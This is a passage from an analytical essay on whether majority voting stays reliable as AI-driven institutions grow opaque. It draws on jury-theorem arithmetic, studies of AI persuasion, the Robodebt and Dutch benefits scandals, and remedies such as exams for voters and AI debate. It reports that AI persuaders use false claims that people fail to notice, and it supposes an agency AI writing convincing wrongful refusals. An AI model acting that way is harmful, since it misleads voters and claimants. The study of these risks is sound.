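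The bloc could be a group of well-informed citizens, as in the miracle of aggregation, but it could equally be the employees of the company whose contract is on the ballot. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. As voters understand less about the question, they also become less able to tell which kind of bloc is deciding for them.

This result depends heavily on people voting independently. People who know little about a question still see the same headlines, which move many votes at once. If shared influences shift each option's share of the vote at random, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lead in an electorate of a million typically varies by 20,000 votes instead of 1,000. The bloc of 2,000 then wins only about 54% of the time and would need some 40,000 members to win 98% of the time. So the vote of an uninformed public may be very noisy without being easy to capture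 through a disciplined minority, and influencing the headlines would work better.

### If somebody shapes what voters believe

Voters are easier to steer towards the wrong option when an institution is opaque, because they can't examine how it works and have to rely on someone else's account. That account may come from the institution itself, a political party or a chatbot that millions of people consult.

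If voters are otherwise guessing, very little persuasion can produce a wrong majority. In an electorate of a million, a false account that 2% of voters adopt makes a wrong majority almost certain.

AI systems are already good at this kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, using 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

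| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their persuasiveness. The AI system normally replied almost instantly with about 290 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

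Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

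This inability to notice false claims matters more to the argument about majority control than the contest with the debaters does. Because people mostly can't screen out falsehoods, a persuasive AI system doesn't necessarily help the side with the better case, and the accuracy of what people learn depends on whoever builds and instructs the system. Some AI models in these experiments were much less accurate than the human persuaders, but others were more accurate, so AI persuasion could also leave the public better informed than ordinary campaigning does.

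When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI system's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

Even so, 1.9 points could decide a vote among people who are guessing. The experiments measured agreement, not votes. As an illustration, if the effect carried over directly to votes and 100,000 of a million voters had such a conversation, about 1,900 would switch sides, which would move the lead by 3,800 votes. If voters otherwise guessed independently, the favoured side would win almost every time. If shared influences already moved the lead by 20,000 votes in either direction, the same shift would raise the favoured side's chance of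 winning only from 50% to about 58%.

Rival campaigns would presumably both use AI systems, and their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the systems, since these companies can decide which positions the systems will produce arguments for.

### Would control disappear suddenly?

When voters share evidence, the proportion of questions on which most of them are misled grows gradually as institutions become harder to understand. The public could lose control almost at once, as the jury theorem's sharp threshold suggests, only if voters erred independently.

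The table compares the two cases for an electorate of a million. In the last column, voters' competence varies by question, spread evenly within 20 percentage points of the average. With this many voters, the majority is right on the questions where competence is above one half and wrong on the others.

| Average competence | Majority accuracy, all errors independent | Majority accuracy, shared evidence |
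|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | practically 100% | 75% |
| 0.55 | practically 100% | 62.5% |
| 0.51 | practically 100% | 52.5% |
| 0.501 | 98% | about 50% |
| 0.499 | 2% | about 50% |
| 0.49 | practically 0% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | practically 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.40 | practically 0% | 25% |

Suppose average competence starts at 0.60 and falls by one percentage point a year. If voters' errors were independent, the majority would be right almost every time for nearly ten years, and then its accuracy would drop from 98% to 2% in about ten weeks. If voters relied on shared evidence, the majority's accuracy would fall by 2.5 percentage points every year, reaching 50% after ten years.

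The gradual version is much more realistic because voters share evidence. It doesn't support warnings that a small drop in voter competence could make democracy suddenly fail. But majority decisions start to get worse long before average competence falls to one half, and a public that was wrong on 25% of questions last year might not notice being wrong on 27.5% this year.

Voters can still quickly go from usually right to usually wrong on a single question. If a benefits agency's AI system starts to write more convincing refusals, the public may become a bad judge of that agency within months, while judging schools and roads as well as it did before.

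### Can voters go by results?

Citizens may still be able to judge institutions by their results without understanding how they work, as bus passengers do. In elections, political scientists call this retrospective voting. Voters keep a government if things have gone well and replace it if they haven't. If this works, the public could hold even a completely opaque AI-driven institution accountable.

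Retrospective voting works only as well as voters can distinguish the effects of government from luck. Achen and Bartels (2004) reported in *Blind Retrospection* that American voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In their most famous case, sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast during the 1916 summer holiday season. Resorts emptied, and that November President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote fell by about three percentage points in the four shore counties compared with the rest of the state.

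Later evidence has cast doubt on the shark story. Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, which is too little to distinguish from zero. They also ran nearly 600 comparisons of coastal and inland counties in elections without any shark attacks. In 32% of these comparisons, the estimated effect was at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones, so the shark attacks may not have caused the New Jersey result.

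Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that most shark attacks don't ruin a local economy and nobody blames the president for them, so there is no reason to expect an effect. That is reasonable, but it leaves the 1916 case as one unusual event with several possible explanations. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to the case. Achen and Bartels have better evidence from their study of droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century, which their critics did not address. They found that voters punished the president's party for bad weather most of the time.

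Voters who do this aren't necessarily foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside a government's control change what voters can learn about it. A drought, for instance, lets voters see how well officials respond. A swing against the government after a drought could therefore come from voters who blame it for the weather or from voters who saw it handle the drought badly, and we can't tell which from the size of the swing alone.

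Luck limits the accuracy of retrospective voting even if voters reason well, because it affects the evidence they all share. Suppose that, because of luck, a good government produces good times in only 70% of its terms and a bad one still does so in 30%. Voters who keep the government after good times and remove it after bad ones will be right 70% of the time. A million such voters are no more accurate than one, since they have all watched the same economy. To do better, they would need to understand how the government works well enough to tell which results it caused.

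Voters also miss the harm that a government prevents. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about $15 in later damage. The voters' preference may still be understandable, because they can see relief money arrive but can't easily tell a useful flood barrier from a favour to a builder. Safeguards on an AI system have the same disadvantage, because a person whom a careful check saves from a wrongful refusal never sees that refusal and so doesn't thank the government for preventing it.

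### Three official errors and who noticed them

Election studies show how voters respond to floods and recessions. Automated decisions about individual people are closer to what AI-driven institutions would do, and three cases show how errors in these decisions are discovered.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters from 2012 if they had filled in a document incorrectly, and it stopped their benefits without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Having a second nationality was grounds for suspicion. Officials decided which applications to check with the help of an algorithm that scored them for risk. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that some families had to pay back tens of thousands of euros, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that the authorities had labelled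 at least 10,000 people fraudsters.

The parents knew at once that something had gone wrong, but each saw only her own case. In August 2013, civil servants at the social affairs ministry were already calling full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*. The minister received letters within months, and the national ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. Journalists, lawyers and a few persistent members of parliament then had to connect the cases and obtain the documents. Parliament's committee reported in December 2020, more than seven years after the officials' warning, and the government resigned the next month.

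At the election that March, the prime minister's party came first again, and the four parties of the fallen government together gained seats. This shows how little a single institution's failure may count in a general election. Voters may have judged the scandal correctly and still voted as they did, because they also had a pandemic and much else to consider.

Beginning in 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. A woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half, would have appeared to have hidden $13,000, because averaging gave her an income of $1,000 in every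 fortnight.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, later concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

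Officials had raised doubts about the scheme's legality before it began. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. Many recipients could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those who appealed often reached someone who recognised the problem. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases from 2016 onward in which a tribunal was not satisfied that the department had calculated the debt accurately.

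Yet the department could lose one appeal after another and keep running the scheme, because each ruling settled only one person's debt. A Federal Court case forced it to stop, almost five years after the first internal warnings and three years after the criticism became public. Australians had re-elected the government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running.

**The 2020 English exam grades.** When the pandemic closed schools, the British government cancelled the summer 2020 exams in England, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to set grades instead. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject, and the model then adjusted the grades largely to match the school's past results. A-level grades decide university places, and on 13 August about 39% of them came out lower than teachers had proposed. A talented student at a school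 with poor past results could lose a university place because of how earlier students had done.

Some experts and members of parliament had warned of this weeks earlier. Students saw the problem within hours of getting their results and began to protest. Four days after the results came out, on 17 August, the government gave way and awarded the teachers' grades wherever they were higher than the model's.

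That reversal corrected the visible harm but caused another that was harder to see. Teachers had graded generously, so the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%. Later applicants and students from other years had to compete with those grades, but no crowd protested outside the education ministry for them.

### What made the errors visible

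Few of the people who exposed these errors needed to understand the software in detail, which supports the view that citizens can judge by results. Students could compare their grades with the ones their teachers expected, and a benefit claimant could compare a supposed debt with her payslips. But the errors came to light mainly through victims, officials, lawyers and journalists, and none came to light through an election. In the two slower cases, a government won an election while the harm was continuing or the victims were still waiting for redress.

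The exam grades reached hundreds of thousands of people on the same morning, and many of them knew one another. The false debts arrived by letter at different times, and their recipients were often poor, ashamed or unsure whether they had made a mistake. The complexity of the method mattered much less. Robodebt's averaging was the simplest of the three methods and lasted for years, while the complicated exam model lasted four days.

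Scattered harm is hard for an electorate to see even when it affects many people. Robodebt's 500,000 victims were about 2% of Australia's population. A citizen who knows 20 randomly chosen people well enough to hear about such a debt has about a 33% chance of knowing at least one victim. The same calculation gives about 1% for the 10,000 people in the Dutch case. Victims cluster in certain neighbourhoods, so most people living elsewhere would have an even smaller chance of knowing one.

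A government that weakens an institution may have left office before the harm appears, and voters will then blame its successor. Other harm never becomes visible. For example, a claimant who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never find out about the mistake.

Results are least useful when the institution reports them. Suppose an agency's AI system wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, and one in ten of the people it wrongly refuses appeals and wins. If the agency counts only successful appeals as errors, it can report an error rate of 1%, which is accurate by its own definition. Voters who rely on that figure are all misled in the same way, as the economic advisers of 2007 were.

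In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, an AI-driven state might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services while people lose their influence over it. Voters who judged the state by those results would be right to approve of them, but might have no sign of their lost influence until they wanted something the state would not give.

All three cases also ended with an official admission of failure. Undiscovered errors can't appear in such a comparison, so the typical error may well last longer than these did.

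### What unreliable voters can still prevent

Elections may be worth having even if voters are poor judges. Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, finds the evidence of voter ignorance more convincing than attempts to prove that crowds are wise. He still defends democracy, arguing that elections make it harder for people in power to entrench themselves.

Elections can restrain politicians even when the average voter doesn't know which policy is better. Politicians who might lose the next election have reason not to rig rules or weaken courts, because their opponents could inherit the advantage. If they try anyway, rival parties can organise resistance. Bagg adds that fear of defeat keeps politicians within broad limits of what the public will tolerate, although voters seldom punish specific misdeeds.

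Robodebt offers some support. During the 2022 election campaign, the opposition promised a Royal Commission into the scheme, and it set one up after winning. Competition for office gave it a motive to expose what its rivals had done. The inquiry came too late to stop the scheme, but later governments have reason to fear a similar one.

If voters' competence declined until they were merely guessing, governments would still lose office about half the time. This would limit how long anyone held power, and governments could not safely rig rules for their own benefit. But they would lose equally often whether they governed well or badly, so elections would no longer give them an incentive to stay within what the public tolerates.

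If incumbents could steer what voters believed, they would face less uncertainty, so even that limit would weaken. Bagg's case also relies on an opposition that can resist as a last resort, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-powered police and surveillance to make resistance harder. Bagg therefore gives good reasons to keep elections when voters know little, but weaker reasons to expect them to restrain a government that controls both the evidence voters share and an automated security force.

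### Officials can lose track too

The comprehension gap also affects the people who run complex institutions, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to them. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the department responsible for benefits policy warned in early 2015 that income averaging might need a change in the law. Ministers then approved the scheme based on a cabinet proposal that did not disclose the plan to use averaging, the scheme's central method. The Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

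Dutch politicians had a similar difficulty afterwards. Their first inquiry established what had happened to the parents but not how it could have happened, so parliament commissioned a second, which produced *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). Both institutions still consisted mostly of human officials who wrote memos and could testify. An inquiry into an AI-driven agency might have fewer such witnesses and depend on AI systems to interpret the records. Even expert members would then share those systems' mistakes.

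Officials have advantages over voters, including more time and the power to demand documents. But rank was a poor guide to who understood Robodebt. Tribunal members, who examined one person's payslips, tax records and benefit claims at a time, repeatedly saw that the calculation didn't work, while ministers with authority over the entire scheme kept it going.

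## What can bring a majority back above the threshold?

A remedy can change who votes, how their votes count, what the ballot asks or how well voters judge. A rise in voters' average score doesn't show that a remedy works. In the earlier example, voters have a competence of 0.9 on the 40% of questions with clear evidence and 0.45 on the 60% with misleading evidence. The average voter is right 63% of the time, but the majority of a very large electorate is right only 40% of the time. Training that raises competence on the clear questions to 0.99 lifts the average score to 66.6%, but the majority is still right 40% of the time. Training that instead raises competence on the misleading questions to 0.51 lifts the average score by the same amount and makes the majority right almost every time.

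### A smaller body chosen by lot

The reversal is weaker when fewer people vote. On the misleading questions in that example, the electorate is almost never right, while a panel of 25 citizens chosen by lot is right about 31% of the time. Across all the questions, the panel is right 58% of the time, compared with 40% for the electorate. But a coin toss would still be right more often than the panel on the misleading questions, because the panel's members are no more likely to be right than the voters they replace.

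A small panel also does worse than the full electorate if voters are more competent than they seem. If each voter had a 55% chance of being right on the harder questions, the panel would be right about 69% of the time and the electorate practically always. A small panel helps only when misleading questions are common, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether they are.

A better reason to use a panel is that a state can pay 25 people to study a question for a week, but it can't pay a million people to do so. This helps if studying the question makes the panel members more competent to judge it.

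### An exam for voters

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, would restrict voting to people who pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates. This is a moderate form of epistocracy, in which political power depends on tested knowledge or competence. He argues that if a jury ignored the evidence, relied on conspiracy theories or convicted a man for his religion, enforcing its verdict would be unjust, even if the verdict happened to be correct. He thinks the same applies to electorates, because they also make momentous decisions that the state imposes by force.

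The exam can bring a majority back above the threshold only if the people who pass it are right more than half the time on misleading questions. It may not select for this, because examiners need questions with agreed answers, and those probably tend to be the clear ones. Suppose the people who pass have a competence of 0.97 on clear questions and 0.48 on misleading ones. They are better than the average citizen on both, but the majority vote of a large group of them is still right only 40% of the time.

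The people who pass the exam could even be worse voters than those who fail. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, illustrate this with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to patients who are already at high risk. Similarly, knowledge may improve everyone's voting, but the people who acquire it may differ from others in ways that make them vote worse.

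In a hypothetical referendum, citizens vote on a cut in disability benefits that would do more harm than good. Half of them are affluent and rarely meet anyone who depends on the benefits. Among citizens who lack the knowledge the exam tests, the affluent vote correctly 42% of the time and the others 54%. Having that knowledge raises any citizen's chance of voting correctly by five percentage points, and 80% of the affluent have it but only 20% of the others.

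| Group | Average competence |
|---|---|
| People who pass | 0.494 |
| People who fail | 0.516 |
| Everyone | 0.505 |

With a million voters in each case, the full electorate would almost certainly reject the cut, and an electorate limited to those who pass would almost certainly approve it.

Ingham and Wiens don't claim that this would happen. They conclude that nobody has a good reason to expect the average person who passes to vote better than the average citizen, since that would require knowing which votes were correct. In Caplan's survey, better-educated respondents agreed more with economists, which is some evidence that they would vote better, but only for someone who already trusts the economists. An exam might also lead people to study for it, which would change who passes.

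Knowledge may not be enough either. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, notes that well-informed voters could still vote to take the property of people who have no vote. A competent electorate must therefore also want to act justly, and no exam can test for that, because anyone can write that they always try to. Outward signs of good character hardly help, since people who give to charity may be generous but may also want the tax deduction. Kogelmann accepts that an electorate selected for knowledge alone might still do better than the present one, and thinks only more empirical work can settle whether it would.

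### Who may exclude whom?

The philosopher David Estlund objects to the exam even if it works. In Brennan's account, Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule, just as a nutritionist who knows what you should eat may not force you to eat it. Brennan replies that he is claiming only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be.

Estlund's other argument is harder to answer. He holds that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, but it doesn't follow that an existing population would do better by giving its educated members more votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed. The people who sought education might be more racist than the rest, for example, and this could cancel the benefit of what they had learned.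 Estlund doesn't have to prove that they are, because the arrangement lacks that justification if a reasonable person could suspect a hidden bias of this kind.

Brennan concedes this for the sake of argument and replies that democracies already do something similar with a minimum voting age, which excludes some capable 17-year-olds and admits many incapable adults. Reasonable people also disagree about where to set it. He considers that a minor injustice and thinks that enforcing the decisions of an incompetent electorate is a much greater one.

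However badly adults govern, they can't stop children from turning 18. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that an electorate chosen by knowledge, however, can keep other people ignorant, which weakens the comparison with age. The paper recalls that critics raised this danger when American legislators considered an educational test for voters after the abolition of slavery. A state that wanted to keep freed slaves from voting would only have to neglect their schooling. Even without bad motives, voters who passed Brennan's exam could keep their power by leaving unequal schools as they were.

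Under one proposal, everybody takes the test, and those who pass also cast the votes of people in their own demographic group who failed. This would restore each group's share of the vote, but it would not help if the people who pass differ from the rest of their group, as a poor woman with a law degree may differ from her neighbours.

A restricted electorate may also know too little about everyone else. Méndez (2022), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, distinguishes the content of a policy from the form it takes in people's lives. Well-informed voters might correctly judge that a benefit will reduce poverty, but not know that claimants can't manage an online application. The Robodebt scheme fits this description, since many people who received its letters couldn't answer them.

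If only a wise elite voted, it would have less reason to listen to everyone else. Estlund notes that it could still listen, and an epistocrat could reply on that basis that people don't need a vote to be heard. But *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that privileged people already tend to avoid learning about the disadvantaged, and that officially classing people as incompetent would lower the value others place on what they say.

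Nobody knows how an exam would work in practice. Brennan acknowledges that a governing party could use it to exclude its opponents' supporters, and that the countries that most need a good exam are the least likely to run one well. He suggests trying an exam first in one American state with little corruption.

An election can also place power with more knowledgeable people. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy does this without facing Estlund's objections, so we need not choose between democracy and epistocracy. This helps only if voters are better at recognising a capable representative than at judging the policy themselves. That is plausible for many technical questions, but less so when all the candidates rely on an agency's own account of its performance.

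### When should a voter stay at home?

If voters know how reliable their own judgment is, the less reliable ones can choose to abstain. In McMurray's model, each citizen's probability of being right lies between one half and 1. If citizens are spread evenly over that range, then in a large election those who are right at least 71% of the time vote and the others abstain, so turnout is about 59%.

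The 71% figure comes from the chance that one vote changes the result. The citizens who vote are right 85% of the time on average, so correct votes outnumber mistaken ones by about 5.8 to 1. In a large electorate, a mistaken vote is then about 2.4 times (√5.8) as likely as a correct one to change the result. A citizen should therefore vote only if she is at least 2.4 times as likely to be right as wrong, which means being right at least 71% of the time.

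In this model, even people with little expertise should vote. If the best-informed citizen is right only 51% of the time, those who are right more than about 50.3% of the time should vote, and turnout is 56%. McMurray also finds that voluntary voting works better than compulsory voting, because choosing to vote is a sign that the voter knows something.

But in this model, everyone is right at least half the time and knows how accurate they are, and both assumptions fail on misleading questions. In the earlier example, 60% of what people might recall suggests that Sydney is Australia's capital. If each person recalls three things, 35% correctly choose Canberra. If only people whose three recollections all agree feel sure enough to vote, the share of voters who are right falls to 23%. On an ordinary question, where 60% of what people recall supports the truth, the same rule raises that share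 from 65% to 77%. Abstention by unsure people therefore helps most on questions that the majority would have answered correctly anyway.

### Changing how votes count

Weighted voting works only if somebody knows who the better voters are. A plan like Mill's uses education to identify them, so it has the same problem as Brennan's exam.

A supermajority rule requires no such knowledge. Suppose a change needs two thirds of the votes, and voters are as likely to judge a good proposal correctly as a bad one. A large electorate then adopts good proposals only if that probability is above two thirds, and bad ones only if it is below one third. Between those levels the electorate adopts nothing, which is the right outcome whenever the existing arrangement is better than the proposal.

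| Share of proposals that are bad | Competence | Right under simple majority | Right under two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | almost never | 70% |
| 70% | 0.55 | almost always | 70% |
| 30% | 0.45 | almost never | 30% |
| 30% | 0.55 | almost always | 30% |

The rule prevents the reversal by ignoring what most voters think, whether they are right or wrong. The rule makes sense if a bad change would be much harder to undo than a missed opportunity, as with a plan to permanently hand a court's decisions to an AI system.

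A two-thirds rule offers no protection against changes that nobody votes on. If an agency has gradually automated its decisions before a referendum is held, automation is already the existing arrangement, and ending it would take two-thirds of the vote. A law could avoid this by ending each automated system's authority after a few years unless two-thirds of voters renewed it, but keeping a good system would then be as hard as introducing one.

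### Voting on the reasons

Sometimes people can judge the reasons for a decision better than the decision itself. Suppose a benefits agency should keep its AI system if and only if the system rejects no more valid claims than the clerks did and pays claimants sooner. Both conditions hold. Voters are right about each condition 70% of the time, and their judgments of the two are independent. When they vote directly on whether to keep the system, they are right 45% of the time.

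Even sensible voters can do this badly. A voter who answers both questions for herself and keeps the system only if both answers are yes will be right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A slight dislike of machines is enough to lower this to 45%.

The table compares a vote on the conclusion with separate votes on the two premises, after which the agency applies the rule.

| Voters | Right by voting on premises | Right by voting on the conclusion |
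|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 45% |
| 3 | 61% | 43% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 16% |

With 11 voters, the majority is right about each premise 92% of the time, and about both premises 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). Voting on the premises works because the majority corrects the errors on each premise before the agency combines the premises into a conclusion. In a vote on the conclusion, each voter combines her own judgments of the premises, including any errors, before the majority can correct them.

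Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, find that voting on premises is clearly better than voting on the conclusion if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, it is usually but not always better. Suppose both premises are false and voters are right about each only 45% of the time. If a large group votes on each premise separately, a majority will probably accept each one, and the agency will wrongly keep the system. But each voter has only a 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, chance of accepting both premises, so a vote on the conclusion will probably end the system correctly, although many of those voting against it will have misjudged one of the premises. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalise the analysis and also favour voting on premises when a group needs to get its reasons right.

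So this remedy works only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong about the premises. People also have to agree beforehand on which premises settle the matter. In the benefits example, someone who thinks every claimant deserves to speak to a human would reject the rule however well the system performed, but whoever writes the premises can leave that concern off the ballot.

### Does discussion help?

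The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources, so that each person comes to rely on evidence that only others had before. This makes people better informed but also more alike. If three people each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, and they share their clues and go with the majority, each person is right 78% of the time. If the clues are right 45% of the time, sharing them leaves each person right only 42.5% of the time. Koriat's pairs showed the same pattern when they discussed their answers.

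Groups are also poor at sharing what only one member knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw only a few, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all of it. Méndez reports a similar doubt from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who argues that discussion tends to strengthen the majority's view even when a minority is better informed.

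Growing agreement can lower a group's accuracy by more than learning raises it. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, model jurors who learn over time while their opinions become more correlated. In their main case, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. The model assumes that every juror starts with a better than one-half chance of being right, so it doesn't show whether learning could raise people who start below one half.

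Organised deliberation is meant to avoid these problems by bringing in evidence from outside the group. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups with a moderator, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. About 300 people took part in the first one, a weekend on crime in Manchester in 1994. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell (2002) found that the participants knew more facts about the subject afterwards and had changed many of their opinions.

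In a deliberative poll, the briefing may matter more than the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on a disputed road through an Australian rainforest and found that opinions changed most while the jurors were being informed, before the formal discussion began. If so, a deliberative poll works mostly by teaching its participants, and its results depend on who chooses the briefing papers and the experts.

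Discussion can also do more than pass on facts. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed estimates was more accurate than the average of all the individual estimates. But these groups were estimating numbers, so they could make their error smaller by compromising on a figure between their members' estimates, which a group choosing between two options cannot do.

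Several deliberative bodies have considered AI. In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries in England spent five days on whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. According to Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021), they preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but valued explanations at least as much for hiring and criminal justice. In 2023, Stanford researchers and the technology company Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries, and in 2024 Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens to discuss AI in Europe. These exercises show what people want from AI after thinking about it, but their recommendations are mostly about priorities, which are hard to score as right or wrong.

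A competent panel makes the electorate more competent only if voters learn from it. Oregon has tried to arrange this with its Citizens' Initiative Review. About 20 randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure for several days and write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010, one panel voted 21 to three against a measure to impose long minimum sentences for certain repeat offences, but the electorate passed it with 57% of the vote. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, voters who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure. But many voters never read these statements. The example also doesn't show that the panel was right, since people disagree about how to weigh punishment against its cost.

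### Can practice teach better judgment?

People learn from experience if they soon find out whether they were right. Training can also help. In four years of forecasting tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved volunteers' accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. This is unusually good evidence because the questions were political and had definite answers. But the scores were averages, so they don't show how many forecasts moved from the wrong side of 50% to the right side.

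Voters rarely get such feedback. Even feedback and money together don't guarantee good judgment, as the football fans and the people in Shaw and Nave's later experiment showed.

### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant could bring voters evidence they would not have looked for. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested this in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. Some researched political issues by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. In a separate survey, 13% of eligible voters said that in the week before the 2024 election they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice.

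These trials show that a chatbot can be as good a source as a search engine, but a higher average score could come entirely from questions that most people already got right. An experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) is more informative because it started with people who held a doubtful belief. They had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory after the conversation.

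That could be enough to correct a majority, depending on its size. If 60% of voters hold a false belief and a quarter of those voters give it up, 45% still hold it and the majority is now right. If 70% hold it at first, the same shift leaves 52.5%, which is still a majority. Voters would also need to have the conversation, and people rarely ask a chatbot to argue them out of a belief.

An assistant can make a majority more accurate even if most voters don't follow it. Suppose a share c of voters follow the same assistant, and the rest judge for themselves, with a competence of 0.9 on clear questions and 0.45 on misleading ones. When the assistant is right about a misleading question, average competence is c + (1 − c) × 0.45, which exceeds one half if c is above about 9%. When the assistant is wrong about a clear question, average competence is (1 − c) × 0.9, which stays above one half if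 c is below about 44%. Between those limits, the assistant's answer determines the majority's answer on misleading questions, but its errors don't change the majority's answer on clear ones. If the assistant is right about 80% of the misleading questions, the majority's overall accuracy rises from 40% to 88%.

Above 44%, the majority is only as reliable as the assistant on every question. Even below that level, the gain depends on the assistant being right where people are wrong. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may repeat popular misconceptions. Misleading figures from an AI-driven institution could also fool them as easily as anyone.

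Chatbots also made serious errors when tested on current events and voting advice. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check more than 3,000 AI answers about the news, and the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Before the Dutch election that October, the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots to advise invented voters with a wide range of views on how to vote. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time.

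### Hearing two AI systems argue

A voter could listen to two AI systems argue for opposite answers and decide which is right, instead of trusting one assistant. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The idea is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Debate addresses the problem, found by Hackenburg and colleagues, that people seldom notice an AI persuader's false claims.

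In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for two possible answers to hard questions about a text, but the arguments didn't help them choose the right one. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with longer debates between AI systems. The judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

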